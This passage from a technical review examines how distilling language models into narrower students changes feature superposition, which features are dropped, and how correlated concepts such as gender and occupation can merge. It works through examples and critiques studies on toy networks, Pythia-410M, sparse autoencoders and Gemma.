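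The features did not share the interference equally. In a network of width $m$, about $m^2/2$ of the most frequent features had small overlaps, which varied less than those of random directions in most of the smaller models the researchers examined. The remaining features overlapped more. Because this limit grows with the square of the width, a student a quarter as wide has room for only a sixteenth as many features with small overlaps. The limit is about 520,000 features at a width of 1,024 and about 8,000 at a width of 128.

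Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on four text collections with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on width. The fitted exponent $a$ was $0.91 \pm 0.04$. At that value, a fourfold cut in width multiplies the width-dependent part of the loss by about 3.5.

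This is weaker evidence than the narrow error range suggests. The fit has 18 adjustable numbers, and 16 of them are values of $L_0$, one for each combination of model family and text collection. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, and the researchers accept that depth accounts for part of the improvement. They also treated tokens as features and measured overlap in the final matrix, which converts the hidden state into a score for each token. A language model must be able to produce every token in its vocabulary, so it has less freedom to drop a token than a concept. Shi and colleagues conclude that the match supports a link between superposition and loss but does not identify the mechanism throughout the network. They did not train students of several widths to imitate one teacher, which would be the most relevant test here.

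### When a student drops features instead

A student can also use a narrower layer by dropping some features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, 50 of them active on average. In narrow layers, some features had directions of substantial length and others had almost no length, which means the network ignored them, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the layer widened, the network stored more features until it stored all 10,000.

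The width at which this happens depends on the costs of the two options. If the network ignores every feature, the loss is proportional to the average number of active features $E$ and does not depend on width. If it stores every feature, the loss comes from interference, which grows with $E$ and shrinks with width:

$$L_{\text{ignore}} \propto \frac{E}{n}, \qquad L_{\text{store}} \propto \frac{E^2}{mn}\log\frac{n}{E}$$

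The two are about equal at a critical width of

$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

With 50 active features out of 10,000, the right-hand side is about 265. The symbol $\sim$ omits a constant factor that depends on how much activation strengths vary, so 265 is only a rough estimate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher of width 4,096 represents 100,000 features, with 100 active at once. The rule gives a critical width of about 690, so a student of width 1,024 should keep all the features, with twice the teacher's typical overlap. But if the rule's constant were 2, the critical width would be about 1,380 and the same student would lose features. The rule is therefore useful only for students several times wider or narrower than the estimate.

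Below the critical width, the network drops some features, which protects the others because a feature it does not store cannot interfere with them. However, the network still stores more features than it has dimensions, so the remaining ones overlap.

Some features in real data are rarer than others. When Guo and colleagues varied how often features occurred, the network stored the common ones first and needed a wider layer to store them all. A narrower student is therefore most likely to lose rare features, which conflict cases may depend on. But Guo and colleagues studied only moderate differences in frequency, and the differences in language can be extreme.

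Overlap is also a poor option for features that are active on most inputs. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed small networks that reverse or sort short sequences. By their measure, reversing needed about 12 features and sorting about 10. When they reduced the width below those numbers, the networks lost features and then stopped working, without storing more than about one feature per dimension. The researchers suggest that sequence operations need the same features on nearly every input, so those features have few chances to share a dimension.

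### A minimum width for students of Pythia-410M

Sarkar and Deka applied this kind of reasoning to distillation. They took a capacity formula from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. If each feature is active with probability $p$, a layer of width $m$ can hold at most $m \cdot g(p)$ features, where

$$g(p) = \frac{1}{p \ln(1/p)}$$

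They assume that features are sparse, that the student keeps the most important ones, and that the hidden layer is the main bottleneck. If the features are in order of importance $I_i$, the student loses all those beyond its capacity, and its loss cannot fall below

$$L^*(m) = \sum_{i \,>\, m g(p)} I_i\, \mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$$

All $n$ features fit once the width reaches $n/g(p) = np\ln(1/p)$. Because $np$ is the average number of active features $E$, this equals $E\ln(n/E)$, which is Guo and colleagues' critical width with its constant set to 1.

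In 48 versions of the toy model, the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93. A simpler formula that allowed one feature per dimension failed to predict the measured losses.

The researchers then counted the features in three layers of Pythia-410M, a language model with about 410 million parameters and a width of 1,024. They did this by training sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a layer's activations into many features, few of them active at once. In layer 12 they found 28,665 features, with an average of 218 active on each token. This gives $g \approx 26.9$ and a minimum width of 1,065. The minimum widths for layers 8 and 16 were 1,147 and 1,186.

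Finally, they distilled the model into five students with the same 24 layers and different widths. They measured the loss as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the teacher at a temperature of 2, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

| Student width | Parameters (millions) | Features predicted to fit | Predicted loss (feature units) | Measured loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
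| 128 | 18 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

Wider students came closer to the teacher, as the theory predicts, but the predicted loss falls by a factor of about 800 from the narrowest student to the widest, while the measured loss falls by a little more than half. Sarkar and Deka relate the predicted loss to the measured loss by multiplying the prediction by 8.97 and adding a constant of 0.623, which they attribute to the architecture. The result fits the five measured losses closely ($R^2 = 0.993$).

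### Weak points in the capacity formula

The formula fails for features that are often active. The product $p\ln(1/p)$ is at most $1/e$, so $g$ is at least $e$, or about 2.72. As $p$ approaches 1, the logarithm approaches zero and $g$ grows without limit, which would mean that a layer of any width can store any number of always-active features. Sarkar and Deka write that $g = 1$ at zero sparsity, which is the sensible value, but their formula doesn't produce it. The error has little effect on their figures for Pythia-410M, whose features are active less than 1% of the time.

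For sparse features, Elhage and colleagues derived the same expression from compressed sensing, but only up to an unknown constant factor. Their five-feature network shows that this factor matters. With features inactive 80% of the time, $g$ is 3.1, so two dimensions should have room for six features, but the network stored only four. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1, the minimum width for layer 12 would fall from 1,065 to about 960, which is below the teacher's own width.

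It is also unclear whether the formula's prediction is too high or too low. The theorem states a lower bound on the loss, but in discussing the toy model, Sarkar and Deka say the formula systematically overestimates the loss and call its prediction an upper bound. If a student can achieve a lower loss than the formula predicts, the prediction is not a minimum.

The estimate also depends heavily on the settings of the sparse autoencoder, which include a penalty on active features. If a stronger penalty halved the number of active features in layer 12 and left the total unchanged, the minimum width would drop to about 610. When Bereska and colleagues used a weak penalty on a small network, the feature count kept rising as they enlarged the autoencoder. They recommend comparing counts only between networks measured with the same settings. Sarkar and Deka give two figures for active features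 in layer 8, about 7,400 in the text and 235 in a table. They used the lower figure, and using the higher one would raise the minimum width from 1,147 to about 10,600.

Every student was narrower than the estimated minimum width, so the experiment could not show whether the loss behaves differently above it. Training a student two or three times as wide as the teacher would test that.

### Why the loss floors may not be floors

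The widest student is strong evidence against Sarkar and Deka's claim that no training method can lower the final losses. It has the same design and size as the teacher, so a copy of the teacher's weights would give it a loss of zero. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come from the training. Sarkar and Deka instead point out that the teacher's width is below the estimated minimum, but an exact copy would have the same overlaps and still match the teacher perfectly.

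Each student trained only briefly, on 30,000 batches of 32 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 0.49 billion tokens. That is 1.2 tokens per parameter for the widest student and 27 for the narrowest. If the wider students were further from convergence, longer training would increase the differences between widths as well as lower the losses. The only longer run that Sarkar and Deka report was for the narrowest student, whose loss fell by another 2.8% after 40,000 batches. Two runs of that student with different seeds differed by only 0.24%, which shows that the result is repeatable but not that training had finished. The flattening of the loss curves doesn't show that either, because the schedule gradually reduced the learning rate, which slows improvement at any width.

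The close fit is less informative than it looks, since the formula has two adjustable numbers for five data points. Sarkar and Deka also fitted a curve that uses no feature counts at all:

$$L(m) = 11.6\, m^{-0.47} + 0.13$$

This curve has three adjustable numbers and fits slightly better ($R^2 = 0.998$). The two fits give different predictions for wider students. At a width of 2,048, the feature formula predicts a loss of about 0.62 and the curve predicts about 0.45.

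The exponent of 0.47 is also about half the 0.91 that Liu and colleagues found. At 0.47, a fourfold cut in width multiplies the width-dependent part of the loss by 1.9 instead of 3.5. The lower exponent would make sense if all five students were dropping features, because the loss depends only weakly on width below the critical width. Guo and colleagues consider the results consistent with their theory. But unequal training could also have flattened the curve. The widest student also has 22 times as many parameters as the narrowest, so it can do more computation as well as store more features. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

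### What the six probes measured

According to the formula, the student of width 128 loses 88% of the teacher's features. Sarkar and Deka trained probes on layer 12 to find out whether the student had also lost recognizable concepts.

| Concept | Teacher (%) | Student of width 128 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 74.0 | 75.0 | +1.0 |
| French | 99.4 | 98.9 | −0.5 |
| Computer code | 84.0 | 86.9 | +2.9 |
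| Sports | 96.5 | 94.1 | −2.4 |
| Legal text | 97.8 | 97.4 | −0.4 |
| Medical text | 97.6 | 97.1 | −0.5 |

All six concepts survived in the student, with probe accuracy changing by an average of 1.27 points in either direction. The researchers suggest that some of the student's capacity shifted from sports to code. But each probe was tested on only 800 passages, so the standard error of a single accuracy is as much as 1.6 points. The gain for code could be due to chance. The drop for sports is a little over twice its standard error, which is not very surprising for one of six comparisons.

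Sarkar and Deka say these concepts survive because they are broad. Hundreds of finer features support a concept such as French, and enough of the important ones remain. This is plausible, but they calculated the number of surviving features, 3,446, and left looking for individual features in the students to future work. The probes also had an easy task, because they used an average over the whole passage, where many words can reveal the topic.

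Most importantly, each probe tested only whether one concept was present, not whether the student kept two concepts apart. If the student had merged legal and medical text, both probes could still have scored well, as long as few of the legal probe's comparison passages were medical and few of the medical probe's were legal. Detecting the merger would require conflict cases, such as purely medical passages given to the legal probe.

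## Estimating which related concepts will merge

Concepts that usually occur together are the most likely to merge. If most nurses in the data are women, a student that merges "woman" and "nurse" can still estimate both attributes well except when they conflict, as with a male nurse. The stronger the association, the rarer those cases are, and the less a student gains by using a dimension to separate the two concepts. Social attributes are at risk because gender, age, ethnicity and occupation are correlated in most text and photographs of people.

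### A linear example with three features

Suppose features A and B each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and an independent feature C has a variance of 0.5. A teacher of width 3 can keep all three. A student of width 2 has to reconstruct them from two numbers. If it can use only linear operations, the best solution comes from principal component analysis, which rewrites the features as uncorrelated combinations:

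$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\tfrac{A+B}{\sqrt2}\Big) = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(C) = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\Big(\tfrac{A-B}{\sqrt2}\Big) = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$$

The best student keeps the two components with the most variance, and its squared error is the variance of the component it drops. It therefore keeps A+B and C and drops A−B.

| What the student stores | How it fills the gap | Squared error |
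|---|---|---|
| A+B and C | Estimates A and B as half their sum each | 0.40 |
| A and B | Ignores C | 0.50 |
| A and C | Estimates B as 0.6 times A | 0.64 |
| A and C | Ignores B | 1.00 |

The third row follows from the correlation, because A explains $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of B's variance and leaves 0.64 unexplained. Merging does better because it splits the error between the two features. The merged student still explains 80% of each feature's variance, but none of the variance of their difference.

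More generally, suppose two features have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and neither is correlated with anything else. The component along their difference has variance $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and a linear student of width $m$ loses it if at least $m$ other components have more variance. If the teacher was wide enough to include that component, the student has merged a pair that the teacher kept apart. In the example, this happens whenever the correlation exceeds 0.5.

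If two attributes each have two equally common values, coded as +1 and −1, and they agree in a share $a$ of cases, their correlation $\rho$ is $2a-1$, so $1-\rho$ is twice the share of conflict cases. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 20% conflict cases. With 10% conflict cases, the difference has a variance of 0.2, and with 1% it has a variance of only 0.02, which many other components could exceed.

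When the variances are unequal, more information is lost about the feature that varies less. If B's variance is 0.25 instead of 1, the stored component consists mostly of A and explains 98% of A's variance but only 48% of B's. If few people in the data have an attribute, the smaller network may therefore represent it mainly as an estimate from a more common one.

A third concept can keep a correlated pair separate. Suppose C is no longer independent but has a correlation of 0.42 with A and −0.42 with B. The best student of width 2 then stores A+B and a mixture of C and A−B, which recovers 96% of the variance of A−B. But the student infers A−B partly from C, so it will make mistakes when C departs from its usual relationship with A and B. A tester who checks only the correlation between gender and occupation could miss this entanglement with a third attribute.

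### Why a student and its control should merge the same pairs

In this linear setting, the student's size causes the merging. Xie and colleagues proved that when a student can store only one component of a matrix, gradient descent leads to the same set of best solutions whether the student learns from the original matrix or from a larger teacher's approximation of it. In the example, a student of width 1 would keep A+B either way. The same reasoning applies at width 2, because the teacher's two largest components are also the two largest in the data. A control trained from scratch should therefore merge the same pair as the distilled student, provided both have finished training.

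Training time matters because networks learn some components faster than others. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyzes networks with several layers but no nonlinear functions, and proves that they learn stronger components (those with larger singular values) faster. If training stops early, a student may therefore miss the difference between two correlated concepts even if it has enough capacity to represent that difference.

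The same principle predicts that a narrower model will lose fine distinctions within a category before it loses broad ones. Word embedding models, which represent each word as a vector, are a good test case. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), they learn the strongest components of a matrix that records how often words occur near one another. The embedding's width determines how many components they keep.

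*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives the order of those components for words in a taxonomy. It assumes that words co-occur less often the further apart they are in the taxonomy, and confirms this in text. In a small tree of organisms, the first component hardly distinguishes the branches, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. With the fitted rate of decay in co-occurrence, the plant-animal component has a strength of about 2.7 and the bird-fish component about 1.8.

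Nava and Wyart found this order in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model. They used a width of 2,048 for both, so they did not test whether narrower models lose the finer distinctions. If the prediction holds, a student should confuse nurses with midwives before it confuses nurses with carpenters.

### Correlated features in small nonlinear networks

Two rare, independent features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, but correlated features are active together too often for this to work. Suppose A and B are each active on 1% of inputs, always with a value of 1, and that whenever one is active, the other is active 60% of the time. They are then both active on 0.6% of inputs. A network with one dimension for the pair has these options:

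- Opposite directions produce two errors whenever both are active, for an expected squared error of $2 \times 0.006 = 0.012$.
- Storing A and ignoring B costs 0.010.
- Storing the sum and reading each feature as half of it costs 0.004, because the readings are wrong by 0.5 each on the 0.8% of inputs where only one feature is active.

Merging again gives the lowest loss. With this kind of data, representing two features in opposite directions is worse than dropping one of them whenever they occur together more than half the time.

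Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on correlated features. Features in a pair were always active on the same inputs, but their strengths varied independently. With two pairs and two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles, so they did not interfere with each other. With three pairs, there were too few dimensions to do this, and the network placed the members of each pair side by side. Features that were never active together ended up in opposite directions.

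The researchers then made the features in the three pairs more common. When the features were active on less than about 5% of inputs, all six kept separate directions. One pair merged when they were active on between about 5% and 15% of inputs, two pairs between 15% and 20%, and all three between 25% and 50%. Merging preserved the sum of the two features in a pair but lost their difference, as in the linear example.

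Correlation alone does not explain this pattern. If the features are active on a share $p$ of inputs and their strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as in this experiment, the correlation within a pair is $(3-3p)/(4-3p)$. As $p$ rose from 5% to 50%, this correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.60, yet merging became more common. Common features interfered too often to share space by overlapping, as rare ones could. A pair of common attributes may therefore be at greater risk of merging than a more strongly correlated pair of rare ones.

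Some pairs also merged because training had not found the best solution, which is another reason to train several students. If a pair merges in only one of them, limited capacity is probably not the cause.

A larger nonlinear network has more ways to keep concepts separate. For example, it could store A with a strength of 1 and B with a strength of 2 in the same dimension, so that values of 1, 2 and 3 mean A alone, B alone and both. No linear function can recover both A and B from that value, but later layers with several ReLU units can. The linear calculation therefore identifies pairs at risk of merging, but a real student may still keep them apart.

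### When interference helps

The experiments with pairs leave out an important property of language, that each word is correlated with many others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input was a list of 10,000 common words, with each word marked 1 if it appeared in a given Wikipedia passage and 0 if it did not. The network had to compress this list and then reconstruct it, so the researchers knew exactly which features it was supposed to store.

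Prieto and colleagues found that interference between related words can be useful, and they call this constructive interference. When "December" is active, its overlap with "Christmas" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is often correct. If the passage doesn't mention Christmas, a negative bias and the ReLU usually remove the false signal.

Narrow networks grouped related words most clearly. At a width of 200, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports and personal names. At 800 the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors clustering because sharing components takes smaller weights. To keep 10,000 features separate and filter out their interference, the network needs directions with a length of about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about 10,000. Projecting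 the features onto 200 shared components instead reduces that total to 200. Students and controls should therefore use the same weight decay, since a difference in that setting could look like an effect of distillation.

In a smaller experiment, the arrangement of features depended on the network's width. The experiment used 12 artificial features correlated like the months of the year, each most often active with its neighbors. At widths below 6, the network arranged them in a circle, much as principal component analysis would. At widths from 6 to 10, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter out interference. At width 12, every feature had its own dimension.

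The circle also shows that strongly correlated features can stay distinct. Each month has different neighbors, so the 12 months get different directions even in two dimensions. Prieto and colleagues note that in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, every component carried significant variance, so keeping only the strongest components made the two features in a pair indistinguishable. Those two features also related to other features in the same way. Gender and occupation are more like the months, because each is correlated with many words that have little to do with the other.

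A network that relies on constructive interference can give readings that are too low in unusual contexts. In one network, the reading for "Christmas" was only about 0.2 when no other word was active, although the correct value was 1. Related words improved the reading for "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it, but the network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when the word appeared alone. A student that relies on context like this would do well on typical passages and poorly on conflict cases. For example, if it recognizes a nurse partly from words that usually describe women, the signal will be weaker when the nurse is a man.

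### Why a cluster is not evidence of confusion

Related features can overlap and still be easy to tell apart. In a network of width 1,000, Prieto and colleagues found that no two month features were at right angles, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in which months a passage mentioned. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for sharing dimensions. Unrelated features may share them because this saves space, while related ones, such as the days of the week, may do so because the arrangement represents their relationship. A high cosine similarity between "woman" and "nurse" in a student could therefore represent a real association in the data, even if the student never mistakes one for the other.

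Clusters don't show that a network stores concepts well, either. In the network of width 200, words that it reconstructed badly still formed sensible groups, and even the science words had subgroups for medicine, astronomy and chemistry. A student may represent an occupation as "something medical" and place it near the right neighbors but lose what distinguishes it from them. Only a test of whether the concepts can be told apart, such as a probe on conflict cases, can distinguish this loss from harmless overlap.

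### Feature hedging in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, whose units should each represent one feature, are a related case where researchers can check whether features merge. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained single-unit autoencoders on artificial activations made from two known features at right angles. The second feature was always somewhat rarer, so the ideal unit would represent the first and ignore the second.

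| How the two features occur | What the single unit represents |
|---|---|
| Independently | The first feature only |
| The second only with the first | The first plus about a quarter of the second |
| The second more often with the first | A mixture, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| The second less often with the first | The first minus part of the second |

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. The reconstruction loss causes it, because squared error is smaller when the autoencoder reconstructs both features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly and ignores the other. The size of the effect also fits the linear theory. In the second row, the first feature was active on 25% of inputs and the second on 5%. The principal component of two such features gives the second about 0.25 times the weight of the first, which matches the mixture in the trained unit.

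Even a weak correlation of about 0.13, in the third row, produced a mixture when the sparsity penalty was low. An autoencoder with a unit for each feature learned both the correlated and the anticorrelated features correctly, so the mixing in those cases came from having fewer units than features.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a language model by training autoencoders of different widths on the activations of Gemma-2-2b. They then added 64 units to each autoencoder, trained it further, and measured how much the old units changed along the directions of the new ones. An old unit that had absorbed part of a missing feature should lose that part once the feature has its own unit. The old units changed much more in autoencoders with 4,096 units or fewer than in wider ones, but the change did not disappear at 65,536 units. In one case, adding a unit for links to style sheets in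 web pages removed part of an older unit for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

This is the closest analogy to a student that is too narrow, but unlike the student, the autoencoder has to reconstruct activations, so all the variance in them counts. It also has to keep most units inactive, which is a second source of mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that autoencoders mix correlated features when the training settings allow too few units to be active at once.

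Hedging also makes it harder to identify merged concepts in a student. If an autoencoder trained on the student has a single unit for "female nurse", either the student or the autoencoder may have merged "female" and "nurse". Shi and colleagues note that determining which one did requires evidence about the model's own representation.

### Ranking pairs by their effect on the outputs

A distilled student usually learns from the teacher's outputs, so a distinction that changes those outputs is worth keeping even if it accounts for little of the variance in the hidden layer. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) includes this in a linear model. If $X$ contains the inputs and $W_T$ the teacher's weights, the student uses the matrix $M$ of limited rank that minimizes

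$$\| W_T X - W_T M X \|_F^2$$

This is the squared difference between the teacher's outputs on the original inputs and its outputs on the compressed ones. Losing a component therefore matters only to the extent that it changes the output, given the teacher's weights.

Suppose each component in the three-feature example affects a separate output. If the teacher's outputs respond $g$ times as strongly to A−B as to the other components, losing A−B adds $0.4g^2$ to the student's error, while losing C still adds 0.5. The student should then keep A−B whenever $g$ is above about 1.12. At $g = 2$, losing A−B adds 1.6, more than three times as much as losing C.

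This could protect gender in a language model, since the model often has to choose between "he" and "she", and that choice depends directly on gender. A distinction that only occasionally changes the next word would be less protected. If losing it added 2 nats of loss on 1% of tokens and none on the rest, the average loss would rise by only 0.02 nats. For comparison, the widest student in Sarkar and Deka's experiment still had a loss of 0.586 nats per token.

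A tester can estimate which pairs of concepts a student will merge before training the student. For each pair, the tester erases the difference between the two concepts from a layer of the teacher, runs the teacher on the distillation data and measures the average change in its output probabilities. The pairs can then be ranked, with a smaller change suggesting that the student is more likely to merge them. The ranking is only approximate, because the teacher may also store the distinction in other layers, and the student may compute it differently.

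Researchers should report the average change alongside the change on conflict cases alone. They should first test pairs with a small average change and a large change on conflict cases, because a student can lose the distinction between the two concepts with little increase in its training loss and still make serious errors about the people it affects.

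## Inspecting the student's internal features

To tell whether a student has merged two concepts, a researcher first has to know how the teacher stored them. This is usually hard because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided the problem in *Sparse Transformer* by building a teacher whose neurons mostly have one readable meaning each.

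### Distilling a layer of readable neurons

Korznikov and colleagues' teacher is a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, a set of neurons that take the current token's activation vector as input and add to it. Each block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on any token, which forces neurons to specialize. In the middle layer, for example, one neuron is active when a character learns a lesson, and another on the word "Today" at the start of a sentence.

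The researchers then trained a student block of 1,024 neurons, any number of which could be active, to reproduce the output of the middle layer's block. The student's normalized squared error was 0.078, so it missed about 8% of the variation in the teacher's output.

To trace each teacher neuron into the student, they averaged the activation of every student neuron over the tokens on which that teacher neuron was active. For a teacher neuron $t_i$ and a student neuron $s_j$, the result is a share:

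$$a(s_j \mid t_i) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_j \mid t_i \text{ active}]}{\sum_k \mathbb{E}[s_k \mid t_i \text{ active}]}$$

The shares for one teacher neuron add up to 1. Swapping the teacher and student roles gives $b(t_i \mid s_j)$, which describes the teacher neurons that are active when a given student neuron is active.

About 20 student neurons held 80% of a typical teacher neuron's total. A typical student neuron drew 80% of its own total from about 150 teacher neurons. One student neuron combined four teacher neurons that respond to the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which have little in common.

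The figure of 150 is close to what a simple count gives. If each of 8,192 teacher neurons spreads over 20 student neurons, there are about 164,000 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. But a student with 8,192 neurons would still have 20 links per neuron if each teacher neuron still spread over 20 student neurons. On this rough count, the smaller size increases the mixing eightfold, but some mixing would occur without any compression.

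Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether a student neuron's weights are a blend of the weights of the teacher neurons it draws on. They predicted each student weight vector as the average

$$\hat{w}_j = \sum_i b(t_i \mid s_j)\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight vector of teacher neuron $i$. The cosine between predicted and actual vectors was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The match is far better than chance, but a cosine of 0.60 means that the predicted direction accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the student's vector. Most of each neuron's weights therefore remain unexplained.

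### Do co-occurring concepts share more neurons?

The theory of correlated features predicts that the student will mix concepts that occur together more than it mixes unrelated ones. Korznikov and colleagues compared the student neurons used by pairs of teacher neurons, using the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(i,k) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \big|a(s_j \mid t_i) - a(s_j \mid t_k)\big|$$

The distance between two teacher neurons is 0 if they have identical shares and 1 if they have no student neurons in common. The average distance was 0.29 (71% of shares in common) for pairs that were active together far more often than expected by chance, and 0.44 (56% in common) for pairs that tended not to be active together.

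The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is partly an artifact of the measure. Suppose two teacher neurons are each active on 100 tokens and 60 of those tokens are the same. The two averages then share 60% of their data, so the distance can hardly exceed 0.4, even in a student that has separate neurons for each concept. Averaging only over tokens on which exactly one of the two neurons is active would avoid this.

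The 56% is also surprisingly high for pairs that are rarely active together, since each teacher neuron is concentrated on about 20 of the 1,024 student neurons. Some student neurons are probably active on a large share of tokens, so they count toward the totals of many teacher neurons. These student neurons would increase the apparent sharing without showing which concepts the student confuses.

### Separating size from density

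The student is denser than the teacher as well as smaller, since it can use all of its neurons on every token. Korznikov and colleagues showed that density alone makes neurons hard to read by comparing models they trained from scratch. For 100 neurons in each model, they had another language model describe what activates the neuron, then use that description to predict whether the neuron would be active in 20 other passages. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

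| Model trained from scratch | Neurons per block | Accuracy of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (eight active) | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |

Replacing the sparse model with a dense one of the same width lowers the accuracy by 0.199, and shrinking the dense model to the student's 1,024 neurons lowers it by another 0.062. Density therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total drop. The remaining quarter may be chance, because the confidence intervals of the two dense models overlap.

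Korznikov and colleagues did not score the student's own neurons in this way. Their experiment shows that a dense student mixes features that a sparse teacher kept in separate neurons. However, they did not distill the sparse block into a dense block of the same size (8,192 neurons), so their experiment does not show how much of the mixing comes from compression.

Which part of the network is narrowed also matters. The researchers reduced the number of neurons inside one block but kept the activation vector that passes between layers at its original 256 dimensions. The block adds its output to that vector, so later layers still have access to any information the vector already contained. Estimates of how much a narrower student must overlap its features apply to the vector itself, which this experiment did not compress.

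### Changing only the number of neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) removed the difference in density. Their teacher was an ordinary feed-forward block with 10,240 neurons from Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google. They trained four students of the same design to reproduce its output, one as large as the teacher. They counted a teacher neuron as matched if its input and output weights each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding weights of a single student neuron.

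| Student neurons | Teacher neurons matched | Student neurons that are matches, if one-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, adjusts for the fact that a small student has fewer neurons to match with. It falls to 7% for the narrowest student, which therefore consists almost entirely of neurons that the teacher does not have. It would have stayed near 73% if narrow students kept the most useful teacher neurons and dropped the rest. Yet the narrowest student's output explained about 85% of the variance in the teacher's output, compared with about 98% for the largest student. It seems to approximate many teacher neurons at once with new combinations.

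More than a quarter of the teacher's neurons had no match even in the largest student, which could have copied the teacher exactly. This part of the mismatch therefore occurs without compression. A researcher who compared the teacher only with a small student would have wrongly attributed it to the student's size.

Strongly active teacher neurons were the most likely to have a direct counterpart in the student. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured each teacher neuron's activation energy, the average of its squared activation, which varied by four orders of magnitude. A randomly chosen neuron with a counterpart had more energy than a randomly chosen neuron without one 94% of the time for the narrowest student and 73% of the time for the largest. A neuron that is active only on rare inputs has little energy, so the neurons that distinguish conflict cases are among the least likely to have a counterpart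 in a small student.

Information from an unmatched teacher neuron may still be present in the student. For the student with 2,560 neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski used linear regression to predict each teacher neuron's activations from all the student's neurons. Regression explained a median of 86% of the variance for matched neurons and 62% for a group of unmatched neurons whose effect on the output the student had largely preserved. For neurons in neither group, it explained 53%. These figures have the same weakness as ordinary probe accuracy when concepts are correlated, and the researchers did not test whether the student could tell two correlated concepts apart.

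In one example, a teacher neuron responds to opening parentheses, and no student neuron closely matches it. The student reproduces much of its effect with a neuron that responds to dashes. The teacher had already linked the two kinds of punctuation, which both set off asides, so the student did not introduce the link. On 87 of the 100 tokens where the student's dash neuron was most active, the teacher's parenthesis neuron was also among the 32 most active in its block.

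### What a shared neuron implies

Whether two concepts that share neurons remain distinct depends on the proportions in which each neuron responds to them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a student has two neurons. The first rises by 1 for a nurse and by 1 for a woman, while the second rises by 1 for a nurse and falls by 1 for a woman. Both neurons are shared, but half their sum gives the occupation and half their difference gives the gender. The two concept directions, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, are perpendicular:

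$$(1, 1) \cdot (1, -1) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

If the second neuron, like the first, rose by 1 for both concepts, the two concepts would have identical directions and the student would have merged them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar arrangement in Gemma 3 4B itself, which they had not distilled. Three neurons were active on the Russian word for "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". None of them represents only the color, but using a tool for finding features, they identified directions specific to "red" that are mostly combinations of a few such neurons.

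Concepts can also have overlapping directions when they don't share neurons. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse teacher has mostly readable neurons, but 8,192 of them write into a vector of only 256 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the typical cosine between their output directions must be at least 0.06. A search for mixed neurons would find few in this teacher, even though its concepts interfere with one another once they leave the block.

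Mixed neurons are even weaker evidence about the outputs. The dense student's neurons are much more mixed than the sparse teacher's, but later layers receive only the block's output, which is about 92% right by squared error. The remaining 8% might be harmless noise or might fall mainly on conflict cases, and its size doesn't show which. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced blocks of Gemma with two kinds of approximation, the kind with the larger reconstruction error changed the model's predictions less.

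### Students with fewer layers

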